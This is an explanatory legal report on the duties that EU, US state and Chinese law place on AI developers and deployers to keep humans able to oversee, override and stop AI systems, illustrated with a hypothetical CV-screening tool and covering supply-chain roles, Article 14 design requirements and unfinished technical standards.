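# Legal duties to keep humans in control of AI systems in the EU, the United States and China, and what they require of developers

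## What human oversight means and which laws require it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means the arrangements that let people understand an AI system's work and correct, override or stop it while it is in use. These arrangements were once voluntary, but the European Union, several US states and China now have laws that require someone to keep a person in a position to intervene. The laws differ on who has this duty and what the person must be able to do. They serve a broader aim, human control, which means that people keep the final say over what an AI system does. Chinese documents usually use the term "human control".

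### Four duties, seen in one hiring tool

Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores job applications, and a supermarket chain buys it to decide whom to interview. Under the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, the software company is the provider because it developed the system and markets it under its own name. The chain is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. The Act lists hiring among the uses that are dangerous to safety or rights, so the tool is a high-risk system.

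The software company must design the tool so that a recruiter can supervise it. The recruiter must be able to see what a score is based on, notice when the tool is going wrong, disregard a score, and switch the tool off. The company can meet this design duty before it has any customers.

The chain must choose people to supervise the system, train them, and give them the authority to reject a score. Even a well-made override button does not help much if the recruiter has only a few seconds for each application or has to justify every override to a manager. Recruiters may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence that it is wrong.

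An applicant whom the chain rejected may have a right to human review, in which a person looks at the case again. Review usually starts after a decision and concerns one applicant, while oversight continues for as long as the tool is running, whether or not anybody complains. Review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to change the result. A chain could handle appeals well without anyone overseeing the tool, but applicants who never appeal would not benefit.

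If the software company turns the tool into an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out actions with tools, such as sending messages or making payments, the new version might look up candidates online, book interviews and write the rejection e-mails. An override is of little use once an e-mail has been sent, but a permission limit applies earlier. It is a rule that the agent must get a recruiter's approval before a step, such as sending the e-mail, or may not take some step at all. Laws that reserve a decision for a qualified person, such as a doctor, are a strict form of the same idea.

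People in the industry often describe human oversight with three phrases, which an expert group advising the European Commission helped to spread through its 2019 ethics guidelines. A person is *in the loop* if they must act before each decision takes effect. They are *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in. They are *in command* if they decide whether, when and for what to use the system, and can withdraw it. A recruiter who approves every rejection is in the loop, one who watches a dashboard of scores is on the loop, and the personnel director who can cancel the contract is in command. Article 14 of the AI Act, which contains the design duty, uses none of these phrases. A supplier's assurance that there is "a human in the loop" therefore establishes very little, because it may refer to a button, an employee, an appeals desk or an approval step.

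### How binding a document is

The word "regulation" has different meanings in the EU and the United States. In the EU, it is the strongest kind of statute, "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", so it takes effect without national legislation. In the United States, it usually means a rule that an agency writes under authority granted by a statute. The rule binds companies, but a court can strike it down if the agency exceeded that authority. The "measures" and "provisions" that Chinese ministries issue are roughly similar to US agency rules and rank below laws passed by the national legislature.

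The Chinese government often issues policy opinions to tell officials what to promote and what to restrain. A company does not breach an opinion as it would breach a statute, but ignoring one would be unwise because the regulators it deals with take their direction from the opinion. A US executive order is also an instruction within government, from the president to federal agencies.

Voluntary guidance is not formally binding, but another law can give it legal weight. The clearest example is the harmonised standard, a European technical standard. A product that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirement the standard covers.

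### The European Union: one statute, with later dates

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Chapter III, which contains both the design and staffing duties for high-risk systems, was due to apply to the listed uses, including hiring, from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law generally known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before that date and moved it.

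On 16 June, Parliament adopted the text it had agreed with the Council, the body of member-state governments, in a resolution published as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June. The presidents of both signed it on 8 July, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. According to the preamble, the reason for the delay was that technical standards, national authorities and the bodies that would assess products were all late, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected.

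The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act will apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin only if their design changes significantly after that date. A hiring tool on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as its provider makes no significant design changes. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

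The Omnibus also changed which systems are subject to these duties. An AI system in a regulated product can be high-risk because it is a "safety component", but AI that serves only convenience, performance or user assistance no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger health or safety, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Omnibus also removed machinery from the group of products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, so a maker of industrial robots will have its oversight duty under machinery law.

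Some EU rules on AI apply before late 2027. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the Act's first prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose AI models since August 2025, with enforcement of both from 2 August 2026. A general-purpose AI model is one that can serve many tasks and go into many products, such as a large language model. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy statute, has applied since 2018 and gives people a right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions. The Omnibus did not postpone this right, so the supermarket chain's rejected applicant may be able to invoke it today.

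### The United States: state duties under federal attack

No federal statute imposes a general duty of human oversight on American companies. The duties come from state laws and rules for particular sectors. Colorado and California regulate automated decision-making technology (ADMT), their term for software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people. California also has separate laws that regulate developers of the most capable models and require clinicians to make certain health-insurance decisions.

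The federal government has spent a year and a half trying to override many state AI laws. The first attempt was a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a 2025 budget bill, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025).

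President Trump then acted alone, issuing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order also gives tasks to the Commerce Department, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025). The order could not cancel state laws. Nor does it make state requirements any easier to challenge in court, according to *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI* in the insurance trade journal IA Magazine.

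The test case was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, with annual impact assessments and risk management programmes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Justice Department filed motion to intervene in xAI's lawsuit*. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act in April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April. It was the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups. Three days later, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court had ruled on a preliminary injunction.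 Colorado's attorney general had joined the motion that led to the suspension, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

The legislature acted before the court ruled. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, here called the Colorado ADMT Act, which applies from 1 January 2027. It relies mostly on notices to the people affected, and it keeps a form of human review. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new Act drops "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It is hard to say how much the lawsuit influenced the replacement, because industry had attacked the 2024 Act from the start and the state had already postponed its start date.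 The episode left no judgment on whether a state may impose such duties.

Washington has kept up the pressure since, mostly with documents that bind no company. The White House published a legislative framework on 20 March 2026 that creates no immediate compliance obligations, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). In June it was offering Congress federal online safety laws in return for preemption (federal law overriding state law), according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that would treat a law like Colorado's 2024 Act as preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. In August the Justice Department also backed xAI against a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools,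 as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. An order of 29 September also affects searches of federal documents, because it makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

The proposal most likely to become law is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. It would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It would leave in place state rules for deployers and users, as well as generally applicable law. On that wording, the supermarket chain's duties under a state ADMT law look fairly safe, while California's law on the most capable models falls directly within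 the bill's scope. That may change, because on 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand, Broadband Breakfast reported. Democrats take over the House in January, and a bill that has not passed by then has to start again. For now, developers have to treat the state duties as valid law.

### China: many rules and no general AI law

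China takes a third approach, with three national laws as the base and ministry rules for individual technologies or services. The laws cover cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and the personal information law gives people rights against certain automated decisions. The ministry rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, and those on synthetic media and generative AI services took effect in 2023. China has no counterpart to the AI Act's single list of high-risk uses, so a developer has to work out which rules apply to each feature. Scoring applicants, for example, raises questions under the personal information law, and a chatbot that answers applicants' questions may also fall under the generative AI rules.

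Three documents from 2026 are directly relevant to human control but differ in legal force. The AI Ethics Measures, from ten government departments, are trial rules on the ethics review of AI research and development. The Agent Opinions of 8 May are government policy on AI agents. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from the national cybersecurity standards committee, is voluntary guidance.

### The main instruments

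| Instrument | Legal force | Start date | Persons bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems in listed uses | EU statute | 2 December 2027 | Providers and deployers |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | EU statute | 2 August 2028 | Providers and deployers |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose AI models | EU statute | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Providers of the models |
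| General Data Protection Regulation | EU statute | 25 May 2018 | Organisations that process personal data |
| Colorado ADMT Act (SB 26-189) | State statute | 1 January 2027 | Developers and deployers of ADMT |
| California ADMT regulations | Agency rules under the state privacy statute | 1 January 2027 for the ADMT duties | Businesses under that statute that use ADMT for significant decisions |
| California SB 1120 | State statute | 1 January 2025 | Health plans and health insurers |
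| California Transparency in Frontier AI Act | State statute | 1 January 2026 | Developers of the most capable models |
| Executive Order 14365 | Presidential instruction | 11 December 2025 | Federal agencies; not states or companies |
| China: Personal Information Protection Law | National law | 1 November 2021 | Organisations and individuals that handle personal information |
| China: generative AI measures | Ministry rules | 15 August 2023 | Providers of generative AI services to the public in China |
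| China: AI Ethics Measures | Trial rules of ten departments | Issued March–April 2026 | Organisations that carry out AI research and development within their scope |
| China: Agent Opinions | Government policy | Issued 8 May 2026 | Government bodies; companies indirectly |
| China: Framework 3.0 | Voluntary guidance | Issued September 2026 | Nobody |

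## Who in the supply chain carries the duty

The hiring tool described earlier came from one software company, but a real one usually involves more companies. The software company rents a large language model from a model supplier, often through another company's cloud service, and the supermarket chain buys the finished tool. In the EU, the company that gave the system its high-risk purpose is usually responsible for human oversight. Colorado splits the duties between the seller and the user of a decision tool. In China, the authorities turn first to whoever offers the service to the public.

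### How a company becomes a provider in the EU

Article 25 of the AI Act lists three situations in which an importer, distributor, deployer or any other third party takes on the provider's role (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*, official online text with the July 2026 amendments).

The simplest way for a firm to become a provider is to put its own name on another firm's system. A staffing agency that does this with a CV screener becomes the provider, even if it has not changed the code. The two firms may agree by contract to divide the obligations differently.

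A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system already on the market and the system remains high-risk. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, a conformity assessment checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned for in that assessment and either affects compliance or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment.

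CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies this definition to a retailer that buys a CV screener for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only extends the screener to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications, or lowers the shortlist cut-off on a settings page that the vendor supplied. Lowering the cut-off changes who gets an interview but involves no new code or data.

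A vendor that defines the scope of its first assessment broadly has more to test, but its customers can change more without becoming providers. CERRE also includes changes to human oversight among those that may affect compliance, so a customer that removes a recruiter's approval step may have substantially modified the system. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

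The definition works badly when nobody has modified the system that fails. In another of CERRE's examples, one vendor's surgical risk score sets the alarm thresholds of a second vendor's patient monitor. If the first vendor recalibrates its score, within the limits of its own assessment, the monitor may perform worse even though its provider has changed nothing.

For software built on language models, the most important way to become a provider is by changing a system's purpose. A company does this if it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, even if it does not alter the technology. On CERRE's reading, building a tool that sends CVs to a rented chatbot with a prompt asking for a ranked shortlist is enough. CERRE is less sure about a general assistant that some HR employees use to summarise or compare CVs while they rank the candidates themselves.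 It is also unclear who is responsible if an AI agent takes on a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it.

Under a separate rule for products with their own safety law, the manufacturer counts as the provider of a high-risk safety component that it sells with the product under its own name.

### What the original supplier must hand over

When another company takes over as provider of an AI system, the original supplier is no longer that system's provider but must cooperate closely with the new one. The Act used to describe this cooperation only in general terms. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) now requires the original supplier, where relevant, to hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

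A supplier can avoid all of this by clearly specifying that customers may not change its system into a high-risk one. The Act does not say whether a line in the terms of use is enough. A customer that ignores the ban still becomes the provider, but cannot demand the documents.

Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This duty applies whether or not the provider role has changed hands.

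Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March, in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, that Parliament's negotiators wanted to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. They largely succeeded. The final text lists AI models among the supplies that require an agreement, and it makes breaches of both duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. Both duties start on the same dates as the other high-risk duties.

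Suppliers cannot opt out of the duty to sign an agreement. That leaves a supplier unsure whether it must sign if it has banned high-risk use but its system still becomes a component of a high-risk product. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a companion to CERRE's paper, argues that the ban should normally protect the supplier, unless it advertised its product for high-risk uses or knew of such a use and accepted it.

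### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

A company that fine-tunes an existing model (trains it further on new data) can take on a separate role as provider of a general-purpose AI model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who is responsible for a fine-tuned model. Companies therefore rely on the interpretation in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, under which only significant modifications make a company a provider. The guidelines are not binding, but they guide enforcement.

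The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The guidelines also give a numerical indicator. A modification is likely to count if it uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the threshold is 10²⁴. If a company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

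A start-up that adapts a large model to the vocabulary of recruitment will rarely come near these figures. It can still be the provider of a high-risk system, because a system's risk classification depends on what the system is for.

### Colorado and California

Colorado's law also distinguishes developers from deployers, but a developer's main duty is to inform its customers. The 2024 Act defined a developer as a person doing business in Colorado who develops or intentionally and substantially modifies an AI system. The Colorado ADMT Act keeps the two roles but narrows the law's scope to technology used for important decisions about people, such as those on jobs and loans. It defines developers, broadly, as companies that supply such technology to others or substantially modify it.

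A developer must give deployers documentation that explains the tool's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it and its known limitations. It must also explain how to use the tool properly and how a person can review its results. Without this, an employer would struggle to organise a serious review, since its recruiters would not know where the scores tend to be wrong.

The exemption for general-purpose technology appears to matter most to model suppliers. A supplier that does not intend, market or configure its product for such decisions should not become a developer merely because a customer uses it for one. The Act does not apply yet, so nobody has tested how much advertising a supplier can do before losing this protection.

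California's ADMT rules put no such documentation duty on developers. The business that uses ADMT for a significant decision has to give the notices and respect people's rights, even if it bought the tool from someone else. A separate part of the same regulations, on risk assessments, comes closest to a supplier's duty. It requires some businesses that supply ADMT to give their customers the facts they need for their own assessments. Many start-ups are too small for the state privacy statute to cover. A Californian employer that wants to know how a start-up's screener works should therefore require that information in the contract.

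### China: the service provider answers first

China's 2023 rules on synthetic media distinguish between service providers, technical supporters who supply technology for the service, and users who make or spread content with it. The generative AI measures, issued later that year, include only providers and users. They define a provider as anyone who uses generative AI to offer a service, including through an interface that other software can call. A company that sells access to its model this way can therefore be a service provider, even if its customers think of it as a technical supporter.

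The provider carries the main responsibility towards the regulator. It has the responsibilities of a content producer for generated content and of a data handler for personal data. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors. Under the synthetic media rules, technical supporters too must manage their training data and review their algorithms, and the authorities can order them to suspend services.

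A "user" in Chinese law differs from a "deployer" in EU law. A supermarket chain that puts a rented chatbot on its website is a user of the model company's service but a provider to its shoppers. If an application calls a model that the supplier has already filed with the authorities, the local office of the internet regulator registers the application, which must display the model's name and filing number.

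For decisions about individuals, the personal information law often matters more than these roles. It places the main duties on the party that decides why and how to process personal data. A contractor that processes the data for that party may act only within their agreement, and the party must supervise the contractor.

### Three cases

If a start-up builds a CV screener on a rented model, EU law treats the start-up as the provider and its customers as deployers. The model supplier must have a written agreement with the start-up. If the start-up rents a finished chatbot instead of just a model, the supplier may also have to hand over documents to the start-up, unless it has banned high-risk use.

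In Colorado, the start-up is the developer and the employer is the deployer. The model supplier is probably neither if it has not promoted its model for hiring. In China, the employer decides what happens to applicants' data and has primary responsibility for it, while the start-up acts as its contractor. The generative AI measures arguably do not apply to a screener that only employers can use, because it is not a service to the public. They would apply if the start-up also let job seekers score their own CVs.

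If a lender turns a general chatbot into a credit adviser, its position under EU law depends on what the chatbot does. Explaining the difference between fixed and variable interest does not by itself make the chatbot high-risk. But if the lender has it assess whether a particular customer can repay a loan, its purpose becomes credit scoring, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as a high-risk example. The lender then becomes both provider and deployer, possibly without intending to, by editing a prompt.

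The lender is also a deployer in Colorado. The chatbot supplier is probably exempt, so the lender may have to run the required human review without developer documentation. If the lender later sells the adviser to other lenders, it becomes a developer and has to write that documentation. In China, the lender is the service provider because it offers the adviser to the public. The model company remains responsible for its own service.

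**A company builds a tool only for its own staff.** The AI Act also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. If the tool recommends employees for promotion, the company is both provider and deployer, and it must meet both the design duty and the staffing duty. A tool that answers questions about the travel policy is not high-risk.

The Act's limited exception for internal use applies to the separate duties for general-purpose models. According to CERRE, a company that uses its own modified model only for internal processes is exempt if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others, the model has no systemic risk, and the use does not affect people's rights. A promotion tool would not meet the last condition.

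In Colorado, a company that builds an AI system only for its own use has a deployer's duties towards its employees, but it has no other deployer to give documentation to. The Chinese generative AI measures exempt organisations that do not offer their service to the public, but China's personal information law still applies to their employees' data.

### Open-source components

The EU's duty to sign a written agreement does not apply to people who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence. A volunteer who maintains an open-source library for reading PDF files therefore doesn't need an agreement with the CV start-up. This exception does not cover general-purpose models, so on the wording of Article 25(4), a company that publishes a language model for anyone to download is supposed to have an agreement with a start-up that uses it, even though the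 company may not know the start-up exists.

Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. This is sensible, because a supplier cannot negotiate with a downloader it doesn't know, but it would leave the start-up with only the public documentation. That is less serious than it would be with a closed model, because the start-up can test a downloaded model itself and keep using the same version for as long as it likes.

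The exception requires an open-source licence, so free access alone is not enough. An AI agent may call a free search engine, but the search engine usually has no such licence. Its operator may not know that a high-risk system is using it, because the agent connects to it only while running.

A separate exemption relieves publishers of open-source general-purpose models of some of their model duties. According to CADE, it applies only if the model is free and they publish its architecture, its parameters and information on its use. Models with systemic risk do not qualify. The exemption does not reduce the start-up's own duties, because a high-risk system remains subject to the Act even if its provider gives it away under an open-source licence. China's generative AI measures have no open-source exemption, so a company that downloads a model and runs a public service on it is the service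 provider.

### Can small application builders comply?

Application builders complain that they have to answer for things that only their suppliers know. The CV start-up must document its system's accuracy and enable a recruiter to notice when something goes wrong, but it has not seen the model's training data. It may not learn that the supplier has changed the model until the scores start to look different, and it has little chance of negotiating special terms with a far larger company. Schnurr cites earlier studies that similarly concluded that providers of high-risk systems in complicated supply chains cannot fully comply by themselves.

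Suppliers reply that they cannot foresee every use of a general model and that answering every customer's questions would be expensive. Many speculative requests would also delay the legitimate ones. Documents may contain trade secrets, and even performance figures can be commercially sensitive. If the duties are too heavy or too vague, suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk uses, including medical ones. Schnurr takes these objections seriously. His paper had support or input from several CERRE members, although he alone is responsible for its conclusions.

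He proposes that a supplier should have to answer a provider's requests only if the provider needs the answers to meet a specific legal obligation, and that the provider may ask for more where the supplier's product has more influence on the system's risks. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, an academic article on the same problem, divides duties along the chain based on control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Under either approach, the start-up should be responsible for its choice to rank job applicants, and the model supplier should be responsible for telling the start-up about known weaknesses and upcoming changes.

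The start-up can design good oversight without the model's weights or source code, which weakens the suppliers' secrecy argument. It does need to know how the model tends to fail, and to be able to test each new version. Providers of general-purpose models must already give system builders documentation on the models' capabilities and limitations, with an exception for some open-source models. The builders' complaint remains strong where a supplier bans high-risk use, because the start-up must then find another model. If it carries on without a written agreement, it may itself be in breach, because Article 25(4) binds both sides.

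Before it commits itself to a model, an application builder should therefore try to get the following into the contract:

- Written permission for the intended high-risk use, which overrides any general ban in the supplier's terms.
- A description of known limitations and failure modes for the exact version supplied, with updates when the supplier discovers new ones.
- Advance notice of model changes, and continued access to the old version for long enough to test the new one.
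- Access for testing, and a named contact who can answer questions after an incident.
- A promise that the supplier will obtain the necessary information from its own suppliers. A start-up that rents through a cloud service may have no contract with the model's developer.

Confidentiality clauses can cover most sensitive material. For the rest, Schnurr suggests that an independent third party could check the supplier's documents and confirm the result to the provider. He also considers letting suppliers send secret information to regulators instead, but Article 25(4) gives no separate legal basis for this, because suppliers owe the information to the provider. The AI Office may publish free, voluntary model terms for these contracts, which would most help providers that cannot afford to negotiate their own.

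## Building a system that people can supervise and stop

Article 14 of the AI Act requires a start-up that sells a CV screener to build it so that recruiters can supervise it. The Digital Omnibus postponed this duty without changing its wording. Article 14 depends on Article 12, which requires the system to keep event logs, and on Article 13, which requires the provider to supply instructions for use.

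### What Article 14 requires

Providers must design and develop high-risk systems, including their user interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them for as long as they are in use, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. A provider can breach this basic duty before anything goes wrong, for example by selling a screening tool that gives recruiters no way to reject a score.

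Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as data quality and accuracy. A provider therefore can't rely on recruiters to make up for a badly trained model. It also has to consider misuse it can reasonably foresee. If the screener is supposed to help recruiters sort applications, the start-up should expect some customers to reject everyone who scores below 50 without opening a CV.

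Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the software should display a warning when the tool could not read a CV. Having a second recruiter check a sample of rejections is the customer's job, but the start-up must identify that measure before it sells the tool, and a line in the manual about "ensuring appropriate human oversight" is too vague to do so.

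"Either one or both" types of measure can be enough, but leaving everything to customers, even where a software safeguard would be cheap, is hard to reconcile with the provider's basic duty, which concerns the system's design. A supermarket chain, for example, cannot easily add an alarm to software whose code it does not control.

### Five things an overseer must be able to do

The provider must supply the system in a form that lets the people who oversee it do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 requires almost no specific features, so the designs below are examples of how an engineer might comply.

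A recruiter must be able to understand the screener's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. An engineer might build a dashboard that compares this week's scores for each job with those from testing and raises an alert when they differ too much. A dashboard that shows only whether the servers are running would not meet this requirement. The screener could return every score on time but give almost zero to anyone who sent a scanned CV, because it cannot read text in an image.

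Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, since people can know about the bias and still give in to it. A warning banner might satisfy it when read alone, but probably wouldn't make the oversight effective. A better design hides the score until the recruiter has recorded a first opinion, and occasionally includes a test application with a deliberately wrong score. A screen that preselects "reject" and requires a written explanation only from recruiters who disagree makes the bias worse.

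The next ability is to interpret the output correctly. Suppose the screener gives an applicant a score of 62. A recruiter may read this as a 62% chance that the applicant will do the job well, when it only measures how closely the CV resembles those of people the company hired before. The engineer should show what the score means next to it, along with the margin of error and the qualifications the tool found in the CV. The design has failed if trained recruiters regularly draw opposite conclusions from the same display.

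A recruiter must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Disregarding a score means deciding as though it did not exist, and overriding it means replacing it with another result. Reversing it means undoing a result that has already taken effect, which is usually the hardest to build because other software may have acted on that result. When a recruiter turns a rejection into an interview, the tool has to cancel the rejection e-mail, or send a correction if it has already gone out, and update the personnel system. It also has to preserve the recruiter's decision if it recalculates all scores overnight, so that the rejection is not restored.

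The last ability is to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". Cutting the power often doesn't achieve this. Suppose a lender's system transfers money to a borrower and then creates the repayment record. If an employee presses stop between the two steps, the borrower has the money but the lender has no record of the debt, and the system may pay again after a restart. To halt safely, the software should refuse new work, finish or undo every transaction in progress, and show the employee which ones it completed. Engineers should also test the button under a heavy load, because a stop command that waits in a queue behind ten thousand applications will arrive too late.

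### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people by comparing their faces or other features with a database, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

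Suppose a stadium may lawfully compare visitors' faces with a list of banned fans. According to *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the guard who operates the system can be one of the two verifiers, and the other can work for a different organisation. To keep the burden low, it can be enough under the same recital for the system to log the separate checks automatically.

An engineer would prevent a match from triggering any action, such as locking a turnstile, until two different people have confirmed it. The design would fail if one guard could confirm twice through two accounts. It would also be weak if the second verifier saw the first one's answer before looking at the pictures, because the checks would then hardly be separate.

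The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation, so the extra check may be missing where a mistake would do the most harm. The rest of Article 14 still applies in these cases.

### Logs and instructions for use

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help providers monitor the system after sale and deployers monitor it in use. Separate articles require providers and deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

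The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. For other systems, the Act does not list the events to record. A useful entry for the screener would contain the time, the model version, the input, the score and the recruiter's response. The employer needs the model version to tell whether a strange week of scores began with an update from the model supplier, and the recruiters' responses could help it notice that its staff accept every score.

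Logs are mostly useful after the event. Before recruiters start work, they need to know what to expect, and for this the provider must supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The minimum contents in the European Commission's *Article 13* include:

- the intended purpose, the accuracy that the provider measured in testing, and the circumstances that may reduce it;
- foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people;
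- the information that deployers need to interpret the output, where applicable;
- the human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation;
- changes that the provider had already planned at the first conformity assessment;
- the necessary maintenance and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

Knowing that the screener is "91% accurate" would help a recruiter much less than knowing that the start-up tested it only on CVs in English and German, that it tends to underrate people with career breaks, and what to do with those people's applications. The start-up can provide this information only if it knows how its rented model fails, which is one reason to secure the supplier's help by contract. Article 13 also requires the system itself to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, so a good manual does not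 make up for a confusing screen.

### Standards and guidelines are still unfinished

Engineers would normally turn to a harmonised standard for details. In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for AI standards. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight and logging among the requested standards. According to the European Parliament's research service, the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only the quality management standard by October 2026.

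The standards on logging and human oversight are both still drafts. The drafters have split the planned standard on logging, transparency and human oversight into three parts, although the German technology association VDE describes it as a single standard. CEN and CENELEC sent out the logging part, prEN 18229-1, for comment in May. CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) carries a warning that it is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice. The oversight part, prEN 18229-3, appeared on 7 August, and the German standards institute DIN took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

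The oversight draft addresses practical problems that Article 14 leaves open. According to DIN's list of its contents, it covers the time an overseer has to react, overload, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. It groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Separate clauses cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and reaching a safe state. The draft also covers testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 mentions only awareness of it. Another clause concerns limits on the risk that remains when a provider leaves measures to the deployer, which may settle how much of the oversight a provider can leave to its customers.

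A technical standard can explain how to test an override, but it is poorly suited to deciding how many wrongful rejections are acceptable from a hiring tool that a recruiter supervises, because that is a political judgement and standards bodies are private organisations. The procedure for these standards has also become shorter. If a draft gets a positive response at the comment stage, the bodies can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). A flaw that a company reported in the oversight draft this summer may therefore remain in the published standard. On 27 November, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness in how these bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

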